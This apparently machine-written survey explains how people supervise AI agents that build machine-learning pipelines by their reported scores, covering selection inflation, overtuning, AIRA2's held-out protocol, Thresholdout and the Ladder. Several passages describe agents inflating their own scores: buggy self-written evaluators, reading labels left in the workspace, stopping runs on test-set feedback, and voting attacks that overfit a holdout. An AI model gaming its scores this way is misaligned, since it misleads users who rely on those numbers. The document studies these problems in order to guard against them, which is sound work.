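# Human oversight of AI agents that build machine-learning pipelines, and reliance on reported scores

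## Supervising a machine-learning agent by its score

A machine-learning agent is a language model that writes and runs code, over many steps, to build a predictive model for a user. The user supplies data and a goal, such as predicting a person's income bracket from census records. The agent returns a pipeline, which is the code that produces a trained model from the raw data, and a reported score, which measures how well the model's predictions match the known answers on some set of examples. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an increasingly common way of working in which the user follows progress mainly through that score and does not check the decisions behind it.

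Agents have quickly become good at building machine-learning pipelines. They are usually tested on OpenAI's MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports that an experienced engineer would need under two hours for 22 of the tasks, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten for the other 15. An agent earns a medal on a task if its result would have earned one against the human entrants. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, cited a medal rate of 16.9% for their agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview model. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0%, with 48 hours per task. The time budgets and underlying models differ, so longer runs and stronger models explain part of the increase, along with better agent design.

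### One turn of the loop

The census task comes from a small experiment in which Chen and colleagues laid out every part of the loop. They drew 1,000 records at random, gave the agent 600 to learn from and another 200, with the correct answers included, on which to test its model, and kept the last 200 hidden. A run then went like this:

1. The user states the task and the metric, here accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.
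2. The agent writes a script that trains a model and saves its predictions for the 200 visible test records.
3. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) executes the script. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the agent for repair.
4. A separate step compares the predictions with the correct answers and produces the score.
5. The user reports the score to the agent and asks for another improvement, and the agent rewrites the script.

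Runs lasted up to ten rounds. Nothing in the loop requires the user to open the script.

In many current systems, the agent repeats a similar loop dozens of times before a user sees anything. AIDE, which later papers still use as a baseline, reduces this loop to a few lines. At each step, the language model proposes a new script *s* from a base script and a short summary of earlier attempts. The system runs *s*, stores it with its score *h(s)*, and picks the next base by a fixed rule: draft fresh scripts until there are enough, repair broken ones up to a set depth, and otherwise improve the best working script by exactly one change. After *N* steps, it returns the script with the highest *h(s)*.

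*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adds more components to the same cycle. (This is a different Chen, at Google Cloud.) One component of the agent extracts the metric from the task description. Others split the labelled data, 80:20 by default, and check for leakage between the two parts. The agent then studies the training data, searches the web for suitable kinds of model, starts with the lightest, and drafts, debugs and improves for up to 24 hours. It returns the version that scores best on the 20% set aside.

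A long prompt can also direct an agent by its score. The one in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) instructs the agent to edit a training file, run it, read and log the result, keep the change if the metric improved, revert it otherwise, and repeat. This loop resembles autoresearch, a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes autoresearch as running unattended overnight.

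In all of these, the score guides the search and is then used as evidence that the search succeeded. Much of the trouble with reported scores comes from this double use.

### The decisions behind the number

The agent makes a series of decisions to get from the raw data to the score. Any of them can make the model better or worse, and some can improve the score without changing the model. The table gives one made-up example for each stage, using the census task.

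| Stage | What happens | An intermediate decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Cleaning and transforming the raw records | Drop people whose occupation is missing, or treat "missing" as an occupation of its own |
| Splitting | Dividing records into those for learning and those for scoring | Split at random, or keep members of one household on the same side |
| Feature construction | Turning raw fields into model inputs | Leave age as a number, or group it into bands |
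| Training | Fitting a model to the inputs | Use logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees |
| Selection | Choosing among the fitted models | Take the top scorer, or a simpler model that scores nearly as well |
| Evaluation | Computing the score | Report accuracy, or a measure that gives more weight to the rarer income bracket |

The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) covers everything from business understanding to deployment and monitoring. The pipeline discussed here covers only the middle stages. Even in these stages, an agent like MARS settles things that a user might assume were fixed in advance. It takes the metric from the task description and creates a validation set if the data don't include one.

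### Training, validation and held-out data

A flexible enough model can memorise the examples it learned from, so its score on those examples is weak evidence of how well it will do on new cases. Practitioners therefore divide their labelled data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The agent searches by trying something, scoring it on the validation set and using that score to decide what to try next. The held-out set is kept from both the agent and its search until the final selection or the final check.

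Papers name their data splits differently, but what matters is whether a score on the data influenced what the agent did next. Chen and colleagues call the visible 200 records the public evaluation set and the hidden 200 the private one. Jiang and colleagues split each competition's data into an "agent train set" and a "holdout test set", and AIDE then takes its own validation data from the portion it receives, so one experiment contains two splits at different levels. *AutoScientists* (2026), which reports on teams of agents tuning a small language model, describes its test data as a "pinned held-out" portion of text, but the log of the run ranks successive changes by what appears to be the score on that same portion. Because that text is held out from training but not from the search, the final number should be trusted only as much as a validation score.

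### Three questions to ask of any score

A user can learn a lot about a reported score by asking who computed it, who could see the labels (the correct answers), and how many attempts came before it.

The agent's own code often computes the score. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes AIDE, in which the language model writes a script, Python runs it, and the metric value comes from the script's output, so a mistake in the evaluation code directly affects the score. In *ConflictGuide* (2026), by contrast, a fixed program trains each candidate and computes its metrics, and neither of the two language models supplies a value. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes a task instruction that falls between these cases. The agent may edit only the training file and must not change the evaluation function, but this rule is only a line in the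 prompt, and the training file also reports the score. A user can rely more on the score when the agent has no permission to change the evaluator.

In the census experiment, the labels sat in the agent's workspace, where a script could read them and raise the score without improving the model. On MLE-Bench the agent gets the test inputs without the answers, but feedback computed from the answers can still guide a search. According to the MARS comparison of leaderboard entries, one agent, Leeroo, stopped a run early once the benchmark's grading library awarded it a medal. This lets the held-out labels influence when the search ends, even though the agent never reads them. *Pro² Agent* notes that the official leaderboard now excludes submissions that used test-set feedback.

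Agents usually make many attempts, and the final score doesn't show how many. The AIDE runs in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* each produced 30 scripts. The *AutoScientists* log records 75 experiments, of which the agents kept eight, including the baseline. *MLExpert* (2026) allows up to 3,000 interaction steps on one task, though a step can be as small as reading a file. The number of attempts matters because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The effect is mild in *ScienceFlow* (2026), whose agent won a medal on 54 of 75 tasks, or 72.0%, when the best of three runs counts for each task. *Pro² Agent* lists the same system at 70.2%, presumably the average over runs. If so, taking the best of only three runs raised the result by about two points.

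### How far off a score on 200 examples can be

The score can be inaccurate even if a separate program computed it, the agent never saw the labels, and there was only one attempt, because the examples are only a sample of the cases the model will be used on.

For accuracy the size of this error is easy to work out. Let *p* be the true accuracy, meaning the share of predictions the model would get right over an endless supply of similar cases, and let *n* be the number of test examples. If each example is an independent draw, the number of correct answers has variance *np(1−p)*. Dividing the count by *n* turns it into an accuracy, whose standard deviation, known as the standard error, is

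√( *p*(1−*p*) / *n* )

In the census experiment, the mean accuracy on the hidden records stayed near 81%. This calculation assumes that 81% is the true accuracy, which is uncertain because the hidden set has only 200 records. With 200 validation examples, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 5.4 points, of the true accuracy, so a model whose true accuracy is 81% can score anywhere from about 76% to 86% by chance alone. The expected number of correct answers is 162 out of 200, but the model will quite often get 155 or 168.

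More data helps slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of *n*. The larger benchmark that Chen and colleagues later built includes a task on Titanic passengers with 45 public examples. At the same true accuracy, the 95% range for that task would be plus or minus 11.5 points. For a forest-cover task with 756 examples, it would be plus or minus 2.8 points. A range of plus or minus 1 point would take about 5,900 examples.

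A user inside the loop mostly looks at changes in the score. Suppose a new script moves the score from 81% to 83%, a net gain of four records. Both scripts were tested on the same 200 records, so some of the luck cancels, and only the records on which they disagree help show which is better. If the new script gets 12 records right that the old one missed and misses 8 that the old one got right, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, larger than the gain. If it gains four and loses none, the two-point gain is better evidence of improvement, but a user who sees only the two scores cannot tell these cases apart.

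The calculation also assumes that the records resemble future cases and that earlier scores on them did not influence which script the agent submits. An agent that searches by validation score violates the second assumption by design, so the 5.4 points understate the possible error in its final validation score.

### Why people supervise this way, and what surveys say about it

Supervision by score is, as Chen and colleagues say, "efficient and scalable". Within four hours, *ScienceFlow* had a medal-winning result on 35 of the 75 MLE-Bench tasks. MARS's best solutions to the 22 easiest tasks averaged about 1,100 lines of code across nearly seven files, not counting other versions. Reading all of that code would take the user much of the time that the agent saved.

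Many users could not evaluate an agent's code even if they read it. Rahman and colleagues describe a persistent expertise gap that agents promise to close for people without programming or machine-learning training. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) applies the edit-run-keep loop to model building that clinicians direct. A clinician may be able to judge whether a diagnosis is plausible without knowing how a training script divides its data. Commercial products have moved in the same direction. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues list Databricks Genie Code and Snowflake CoCo among the tools that plan and carry out multi-step work inside a customer's data platform.

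Researchers also mostly judge agents by outcomes. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 systems in which agents automate several stages of a pipeline. All 23 used end-to-end task performance as the main criterion, and none reported a quantitative measure of the quality of decisions at each stage. Twenty attempted some intermediate check, typically a pass/fail test or a later analysis of which components helped. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues do not claim that their review is exhaustive, and they propose their own evaluation tool, which gives them a reason to find this gap. But because the result was the same for all 23 systems, a few missed papers would not change the overall finding.

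The worry about judging an agent only by its outcome is what Zhou and colleagues call the silent failure, in which the agent finishes without an error message but the result is wrong or incomplete. The process can also be faulty when the result is right. Rahman and colleagues cite a benchmark, DSEval, in which up to 27% of failures came from agents silently corrupting the state of their data, for example by overwriting a table that later steps need, even where the final output was correct. *AdaPRA* (2026) attributes much of the remaining shortfall in agents' benchmark scores to mistakes in intermediate steps, some of which don't appear in the record of what the agent did.

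There is less evidence about the person supervising the agent. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) found that evaluations concentrate on assistants that follow a human's instructions step by step or on agents that work entirely alone. Neither case matches a user who gives the agent a score each round and asks for a better one. Chen and colleagues (2026) found no studies that directly examined this arrangement in the earlier work they reviewed.

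## Why the best score of many attempts is too high, and what held-out data corrects

A single score on 200 examples can differ from the true accuracy by about 5 points in either direction. If an agent writes 50 scripts and returns the one with the highest score, that score is too high on average, because picking the top score favours scripts that scored well by luck. This effect is known as selection inflation.

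### The expected best of *k* attempts

The easiest case to calculate is a search that achieves nothing. Suppose an agent produces *k* scripts that all have the same true accuracy *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated to one another. On *n* examples each score is roughly *p* + σ*Z*, where σ is the standard error, as before, and *Z* is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is then *p* plus σ times the largest of *k* such draws. If *m*ₖ is the average size of that largest draw,

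expected best score ≈ *p* + *m*ₖ × √( *p*(1−*p*) / *n* )

The value of *m*ₖ depends only on *k*. The largest of *k* draws is below *z* with probability Φ(*z*)ᵏ, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single draw is below *z*. The mean of that distribution is *m*ₖ, which is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. In the census task, the standard error was 2.8 points at a true accuracy of 81%, so the best of 50 attempts should score about 6.2 points too high, or 87%.

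| Attempts | *m*ₖ | Expected best score, 200 examples | Expected best score, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 85.3% | 81.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 90.0% | 82.8% |

The true accuracy is 81% in every cell. (With 200 examples and many attempts, the normal approximation is a few tenths of a point too high.) A user who watches only the best score so far would see it climb to about 85% after ten scripts and 87% after 50, and would probably take this for steady progress.

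Going from 50 attempts to 1,000 increases the inflation by only a little, less than 3 points on the small validation set. Using 25 times as much validation data cuts the inflation to a fifth, whatever the number of attempts.

### When attempts are alike, or differ in quality

Real agents rarely make 50 unrelated attempts. AIDE, for example, usually changes one thing at a time, so a new script gets mostly the same records right and wrong as the script it was edited from. If the validation set happens to contain easy records, all the scores go up together, which doesn't help one script beat another. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ).

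A user can estimate ρ from the scripts' saved predictions. If two scripts have the same accuracy *p*, and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the examples, then 1−ρ = *d* / (2*p*(1−*p*)). At 81% accuracy, two scripts with unrelated mistakes would differ in this way on about 62 of 200 records. If they differ on only 20, then 1−ρ is 0.32, and the expected best score of 50 scripts falls from 87.2% to 84.6%.

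This calculation still assumes the agent planned all its attempts in advance. In practice, the agent builds each new script on earlier ones that scored well, so it can accumulate choices that suit the particular validation records. Theoretical bounds for this adaptive reuse allow larger errors than the formula here.

Candidates also differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies have standard deviation τ and the scoring noise has standard deviation σ, the winner's score exceeds the average by about *m*ₖ√(σ²+τ²), and a share τ²/(σ²+τ²) of that lead reflects higher true accuracy. Half of the lead will disappear on new data if τ equals σ, but nearly all of it will remain if τ is much larger.

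*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from sentiment analysis, with 80 candidate rules for deciding which cases to escalate to another model. On one dataset, the rule that scored best on the selection data gained 2.24 points there in macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight. The same rule gained 0.67 points on a confirmation set and 1.02 on the test set. On a second dataset, the corresponding gains were 1.30, 0.71 and 1.71, so the test gain was larger than the selection gain. Confirmation and test scores also vary by chance, so in a single comparison the held-out gain can be higher or lower than the selection gain.

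### The cost of choosing the wrong script

Luck can change which script the agent picks, which is a more serious problem than an inflated score. If luck raised every score by the same amount, the agent would still pick the right script and only the reported number would be wrong.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) let an oracle choose an agent's final submission on MLE-Bench by its test score instead of its validation score. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping group at Meta. This gain from choosing better among scripts the agent had already written was about as large as the gain from redesigning the agent. The 2025 paper's best combination of search strategy and code-editing operations raised the medal rate on a smaller version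 of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%.

No real user can choose by test score, and the oracle's result is somewhat inflated, because the best test score among many scripts is also partly luck. The 9 to 13 points are therefore better read as an upper limit on what a better selection rule could recover. *ScienceFlow* cites the same work for a related problem, that the validation–test gap can misdirect the search long before the final choice. For example, an agent can waste its next ten steps improving a script that scored well by luck.

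*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) tries a different way to make the final choice. It takes the two to ten scripts with the highest validation scores from a search that may contain hundreds, and has a language model judge which will do best on the test data. The baselines include a random pick from these top scripts, which is sensible because their validation scores may be so close that their order is mostly luck.

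Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between validation and test scores under controlled conditions in *FML-bench*. They ran six agents three times on each of 18 research tasks, with 100 scored attempts per run. The agents saw only validation results, and the benchmark then scored the best version once on test data. As a share of the metric's full range, the average gap was between 0.025 and 0.045, depending on the agent, while the average improvement on test data was between 0.132 and 0.193. Each agent's gap was between 13% and 30% of its improvement. The average gaps ignore sign, so they also count runs that did better on test data than on validation data, and the typical inflation is probably smaller.

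### Overtuning

A validation–test gap is nearly unavoidable after a search, but it doesn't mean that the search did harm. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the gap from the damage. They study hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. A tuning program tries one configuration after another and keeps as its current leader the one with the lowest validation error. They define

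- the gap (they call it meta-overfitting) as the current leader's true error minus its validation error;
- overtuning as the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader so far.

Suppose three successive leaders have validation errors of 20%, 18% and 17%, and true errors of 21%, 19% and 20%. The final leader's true error is 3 points higher than its validation error. Overtuning is only 1 point, because the search replaced a leader whose true error was 19% with one whose true error was 20%. If the true errors had been 23%, 21% and 20%, the final gap would still be 3 points, but there would be no overtuning. To compare tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement any leader achieved over the starting configuration. Here the ratio is 1/2, so the search lost half of what it had gained. A ratio above 1 means the final configuration is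 worse than the starting one.

They computed this for tuning runs from seven published collections. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement. About 10% scored above 1, meaning they ended up worse than they started. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved the true result by less than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% ended up worse than they started.

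To find out what drives overtuning, they analysed 14,400 runs that each tried 500 random configurations. Their fitted coefficients imply that going from 500 labelled examples to 5,000 roughly halves the odds of any overtuning. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and uses each in turn for scoring, so every example contributes to the score. Repeating that five times cuts the odds by nearly 40% compared with a single 80:20 split, but requires 25 training runs per candidate instead of one. Longer searches overtune more often, but the effect levels off, and the fitted odds are about the same after 250 configurations as after 500. That is roughly what the slow growth of *m*ₖ would suggest.

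It's harder to say how often agents overtune. These programs varied the settings of one learning algorithm at a time, while an agent can also rewrite the data preparation and the features. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) raises the same concern about preprocessing choices. It notes that overtuning may become visible only after many configurations have been tried, and that researchers have not agreed on a remedy.

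### Luck in the run and luck in the score

Running the same agent twice on the same task can give quite different models. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working script that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The agents could train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check their work on 100,000 flights from 2006. The final score came from a million other 2006 flights that no agent saw. The metric was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

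Six pairings of an agent program with a language model were each run 52 times under fixed settings. Among the runs that followed the task's data rules, scores within a pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. When two agents on the same model were compared by the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Telling the closer pairs apart reliably would take dozens of runs of each agent, and in one case more than a hundred. A user who tries two agents once each and keeps the one with the better score has learned very little about which is better.

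The user may still have a better model, though. Keeping the best of three rule-following attempts, as judged on the 100,000 evaluation flights, raised the median score on the unseen million by 0.0081. The best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Multiplying *m*ₖ by the run-to-run standard deviation predicts about 0.009 and 0.016, so the arithmetic is nearly the same as for selection inflation, but here the gain is real. The runs had produced models of different quality, and the evaluation set was large enough to tell them apart. The standard error of an AUC on 100,000 flights is about 0.0015, which accounts for only about 2% of the variance between runs. An oracle that chose on the unseen flights would have done at most 0.00005 better on average. (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka specified this selection rule after they had scored the runs, so it is a retrospective result.)

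The evaluation flights and the unseen million both came from 2006, so they share whatever was peculiar to that year. On a million flights from 2007, the rule-following models kept only a third of their average gain over the starting script, 0.0092 instead of 0.0280. All 446 had matched or beaten the starting script on the 2006 flights, but 33 did worse than it on the 2007 flights. The benefit of picking the best of three fell to 0.0022. Held-out data corrects for luck in which records the agent tuned on. Held-out records from the same period can't correct for what was peculiar to that period, and they don't reveal leakage that affects both the tuning and held-out records.

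### How AIRA2 separates search from selection

AIRA2 is an agent from Meta that runs up to eight workers at once, each with its own graphics processor (GPU). Its evaluation protocol is the most complete attempt in this literature to stop a search from distorting its own scores.

1. Before the search starts, a program divides the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for final selection. It does this once, and every run on that task uses the same division.
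2. The workers receive the training portion with its labels. They never see the labels of the other two portions.
3. When a worker submits a solution, a central program runs it in a separate container, a sandbox that the worker doesn't control.
4. The worker gets back one number, the score on the search portion. The central program uses the same number to decide which solutions to develop further.
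5. When time runs out, the central program picks the solution with the best score on the selection portion, which the search has never used.
6. The benchmark scores that solution's predictions on the competition's test data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues' name D_val is a little confusing, because the search portion (D_search) serves as the validation set, while D_val is a held-out set used for final selection. A user who copies the protocol should not report the winner's D_val score as its accuracy, because choosing by that score inflates it again, though usually by less. With five equally good finalists that make unrelated mistakes and are scored on 200 examples, the inflation would be about 3.2 points. In AIRA2's experiments, the score without this inflation comes from the test data.

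To see what the protocol contributes, they removed it and let the workers make their own splits and compute their own scores. The results below are average percentile ranks on 30 MLE-Bench competitions, where 100 means first place on the human leaderboard and 0 means last.

| Running time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
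| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives smaller gains (13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72) than its results table and doesn't explain the mismatch. The standard errors of the 24- and 72-hour averages are between 3.4 and 4.3 points, so the benefit is clear with either set of figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Is the problem overfitting or noisy scoring?

Without the protocol, another 48 hours of searching brought no improvement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that inconsistent scoring caused the drop in performance that earlier researchers found in long searches. They report that those researchers attributed the drop to overfitting, in which the agent adapts its solutions to quirks of the validation records.

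If an agent makes a separate split for every solution, each one is tested on a different set of records. The scores then no longer share the same sampling luck, so the factor √(1−ρ) moves towards 1, and a mediocre solution can win because its split was easy. Agents also write faulty evaluation code. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether it was a tie. The agent's code stored the correct answers as text but specified the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the labels for the scoring function. The function then returned an error of exactly 0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that ranks solutions by this score will keep the faulty one in the lead indefinitely, since no other solution can beat it. The more scripts an agent writes, the more likely one of them is to contain a bug like this.

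Their main evidence comes from the runs with the protocol. Solutions chosen by their search score got better on test data throughout the 72 hours, whereas they should have got worse if the agents were overfitting the search portion. Choosing by the search portion also worked almost as well as choosing by the untouched selection portion. An oracle choosing by test score would have gained only about 4 more percentile points at 24 hours, and slightly less at 72.

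This is good evidence that overfitting was minor under the protocol. It's weaker evidence about the earlier agents, because the protocol changes several things at once. It fixes the split, takes scoring away from the agent and hides the labels. An agent that makes its own splits has all the labels, so it can tune to them or train on them in ways that AIRA2's workers can't. Any of these changes could explain why the decline disappears. The experiment also used one language model for both versions and stopped at 72 hours, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that real overfitting could become a problem with more computing power.

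The results table also gives some support to their view. The protocol had already added 16.5 points after three hours, before a long search could have done much damage. Without it, the percentile rank later fell only from 56.8 to 56.3, well within the error, while the share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. That looks more like a search that has stalled on bad scores than one that is steadily overfitting.

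Research on conventional tuning makes the role of changing splits less clear. Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new split for every configuration made overtuning slightly more common across all settings. But with a single validation split and AUC as the metric, it led to better choices, with a true error about 0.006 lower, even though it widened the validation–test gap. A fixed split can favour the same configurations every time, and fresh splits spread that risk. So changing splits alone may not explain the loss of 15 points or more in AIRA2's ablation. The agents' control over the scoring procedure, including bugs in it, probably explains a large part of the loss.

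The same literature is divided on whether longer searches widen the gap. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 17 datasets that found no significant relation and a study of 64 datasets that found one for search methods that learn from earlier scores. Older work on Kaggle competitions found little overfitting from repeated use of the public test data. In Schneider and colleagues' own comparison, two methods that learn from earlier scores overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts when they did.

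Both explanations give someone setting up an agent reason to score every attempt on the same records, with a program that the agent can't change. They differ on how much a separate selection set helps. In AIRA2's runs, it improved the chosen solution very little.

### What held-out data costs

AIRA2 sets aside a fifth of the labelled data and doesn't retrain the chosen solution on the full data afterwards. With 50,000 labelled records, this loss is small, and the search and selection portions have 5,000 records each. With 1,000 records, they have 100 each, so an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of 3.9 points. Losing data to the protocol therefore matters most on small datasets, where selection inflation is also worst. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which reserving a separate selection set made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning.

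AIRA2's results don't show how much holding out a fifth of the training data hurt its performance. It used the same language model as most of its competitors, and its percentile rank after 24 hours, 71.8, was higher than theirs even though they had access to all of the training data. But AIRA2 used eight GPUs, and most of the competitors had one. A user can recover some of the lost data by retraining the chosen pipeline on everything, as the tuning runs in the 14,400-run analysis did. The held-out score then describes a slightly different model, usually slightly worse than the one in use.

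A person also has to prepare the splits for each task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they think an agent could do it. A random split like theirs would be wrong for the census task if it put members of one household on both sides.

The held-out set also needs to be large if the user wants to measure the gap. Suppose a script scores *a* on *n* validation examples and *b* on *n* different held-out examples. Both scores are noisy, so the standard error of the difference *a*−*b* is √2 times that of a single score, and chance alone will produce differences of up to about

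1.96 × √( 2*p*(1−*p*) / *n* )

in 95% of cases. At 81% accuracy this is 7.7 points for two sets of 200 and 1.5 points for two sets of 5,000. To make a gap of 1 point stand out, each set would need about 11,800 examples. Even these figures are generous, because a true gap of exactly that size would go unnoticed half the time. To catch a gap four times out of five, it would have to be about 11 points with sets of 200, or 2.2 points with sets of 5,000.

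The best of 50 unrelated attempts on 200 examples is inflated by only 6.2 points. A user with 200 validation records and 200 held-out records, as in the census experiment, will often see no convincing gap between the two scores even when the validation score is inflated by the full 6.2 points. A small difference between scores on two sets of this size is therefore poor evidence that the validation score can be trusted.

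The held-out score is useful even when it can't establish a gap. If the user checks one finished script once on the held-out set, the score is right on average, give or take 5.4 points with 200 examples, and reporting it instead of the validation score removes the inflation. This stops working if the user dislikes the result, sends the agent back to improve the script and checks again. Unless something limits what each check reveals, the held-out set gradually becomes a second validation set. After ten such rounds with 200 examples, the best held-out score could be more than 4 points too high.

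## Limiting the agent's feedback and rebuilding its result from a short description

The figure of 4 points for ten checks assumes that each new script ignores what the earlier checks revealed. If the user or the agent learns from each result, the error can grow much larger. Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis, and their remedies limit what each check reveals. A newer method, designed for AI agents, rebuilds the agent's result from a short description to see whether the rebuilt version gets a similar score.

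### How reuse can defeat a validation set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst applying a common method to data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random features and gave each record a random label, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the records for training and held out the other half. The analyst computed how strongly each feature correlated with the label in both halves and kept the features whose correlations had the same sign and were large enough in both. The analyst then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 remaining features with the strongest training correlations.

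The resulting model scored over 63% on the held-out records. With 10,000 records the standard error is only half a percentage point, so sampling luck can't explain the result. The analyst learned very little from each check, but hundreds of checks together gave enough information to fit the model to the quirks of the held-out records.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no features at all. Someone submits random guesses at a list of yes/no labels, keeps the guesses that score at least 50%, and lets them vote on each label. Each of these guesses does slightly better than chance on the validation labels, and the vote adds up the small advantages. A rough calculation for 200 labels gives these scores:

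| Random submissions | Best single guess | Vote of the better guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 61% |
| 200 | 60% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 89% |

The true accuracy is 50% in every cell. An agent has no reason to submit random guesses, but if it averages the predictions of its best-scoring scripts, it combines them in much the same way.

A counting argument explains why feedback makes such a difference. For one model fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score is wrong by more than ε to 2·exp(−2*n*ε²), where *n* is the number of validation examples. For ten models fixed in advance, the limit on the chance that any of them is wrong by that much is ten times as high. With 200 examples, this guarantees with 95% confidence that all ten scores are accurate to within about 12 points.

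With feedback, the eleventh script can depend on the first ten scores. Each score on 200 examples takes one of 201 values, so there are 201¹⁰ possible histories, and each could lead to a different script. The guarantee has to cover all of those scripts, which weakens it to 38 points. A real agent may not do that badly, but the theory no longer rules it out. Each remedy below reduces either the number of different models that the feedback could lead to or how strongly those models depend on individual records.

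### Thresholdout, the reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' method lets the analyst do anything with the training data but puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst sends it a query, such as the accuracy of a model. The program works as follows:

1. The user sets a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. The program adds random noise to the threshold.
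2. For each query, it computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. It adds fresh noise to the threshold and compares the result with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average with some noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces *B* by one.
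6. When *B* reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose *T* is 4 points. If a model scores 83% on the training data and 81% on the held-out data, the analyst will usually get the answer 83% and learn only that the two scores are close. If the model scores 95% and 81%, the analyst will get an answer near 81% and use up one unit of the budget. The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single held-out record, a property known as differential privacy, so the analyst can't use the answers to fit individual records.

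In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies within about 4 points of the truth, and the model no longer overfitted the held-out set. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features slightly informative, the analyst still found a good model.

The guarantee allows a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of held-out records, *n*, provided that few of the queries reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this condition as a limitation because the method can handle only about *n*² such queries. The constants in the proof are a bigger obstacle for most users. For 50 queries, seven of which may reveal overfitting, and an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 36 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser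 ones with 10,000 records.

Another difficulty is that flexible models often score near 100% on their training data, so almost every query about them would use up some of the budget. The guarantee also holds if another estimate replaces the training average, so an agent could supply a score from its own split of the training data, which would usually be closer to the held-out score.

### The Ladder

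An agent searching for the best model doesn't need an accurate score for every failed attempt. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm therefore reports a new score only if the model beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. For example, if the best score is 80% and the step is 1 point, the algorithm reports 80% for a model that scores 80.6% and 82% for one that scores 82.3%.

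Reporting a new score only when it beats the previous best by a full point keeps the number of possible feedback histories small, because a score between 0% and 100% can rise by a full point at most 100 times. Blum and Hardt prove that after *k* submissions scored on *n* test examples, the reported best score is off by at most about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Under ordinary score feedback, their voting attack produces an error that grows as √(*k*/*n*), which is far worse for large *k*.

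The Ladder also has a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new model with the previous best on each example and reports a new score only if the average gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. In a test of the voting attack on 4,000 labels, ordinary feedback became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what the best of *k* random guesses would show. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own scores. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the restriction did little harm, but the only evidence that it helps comes from the attack.

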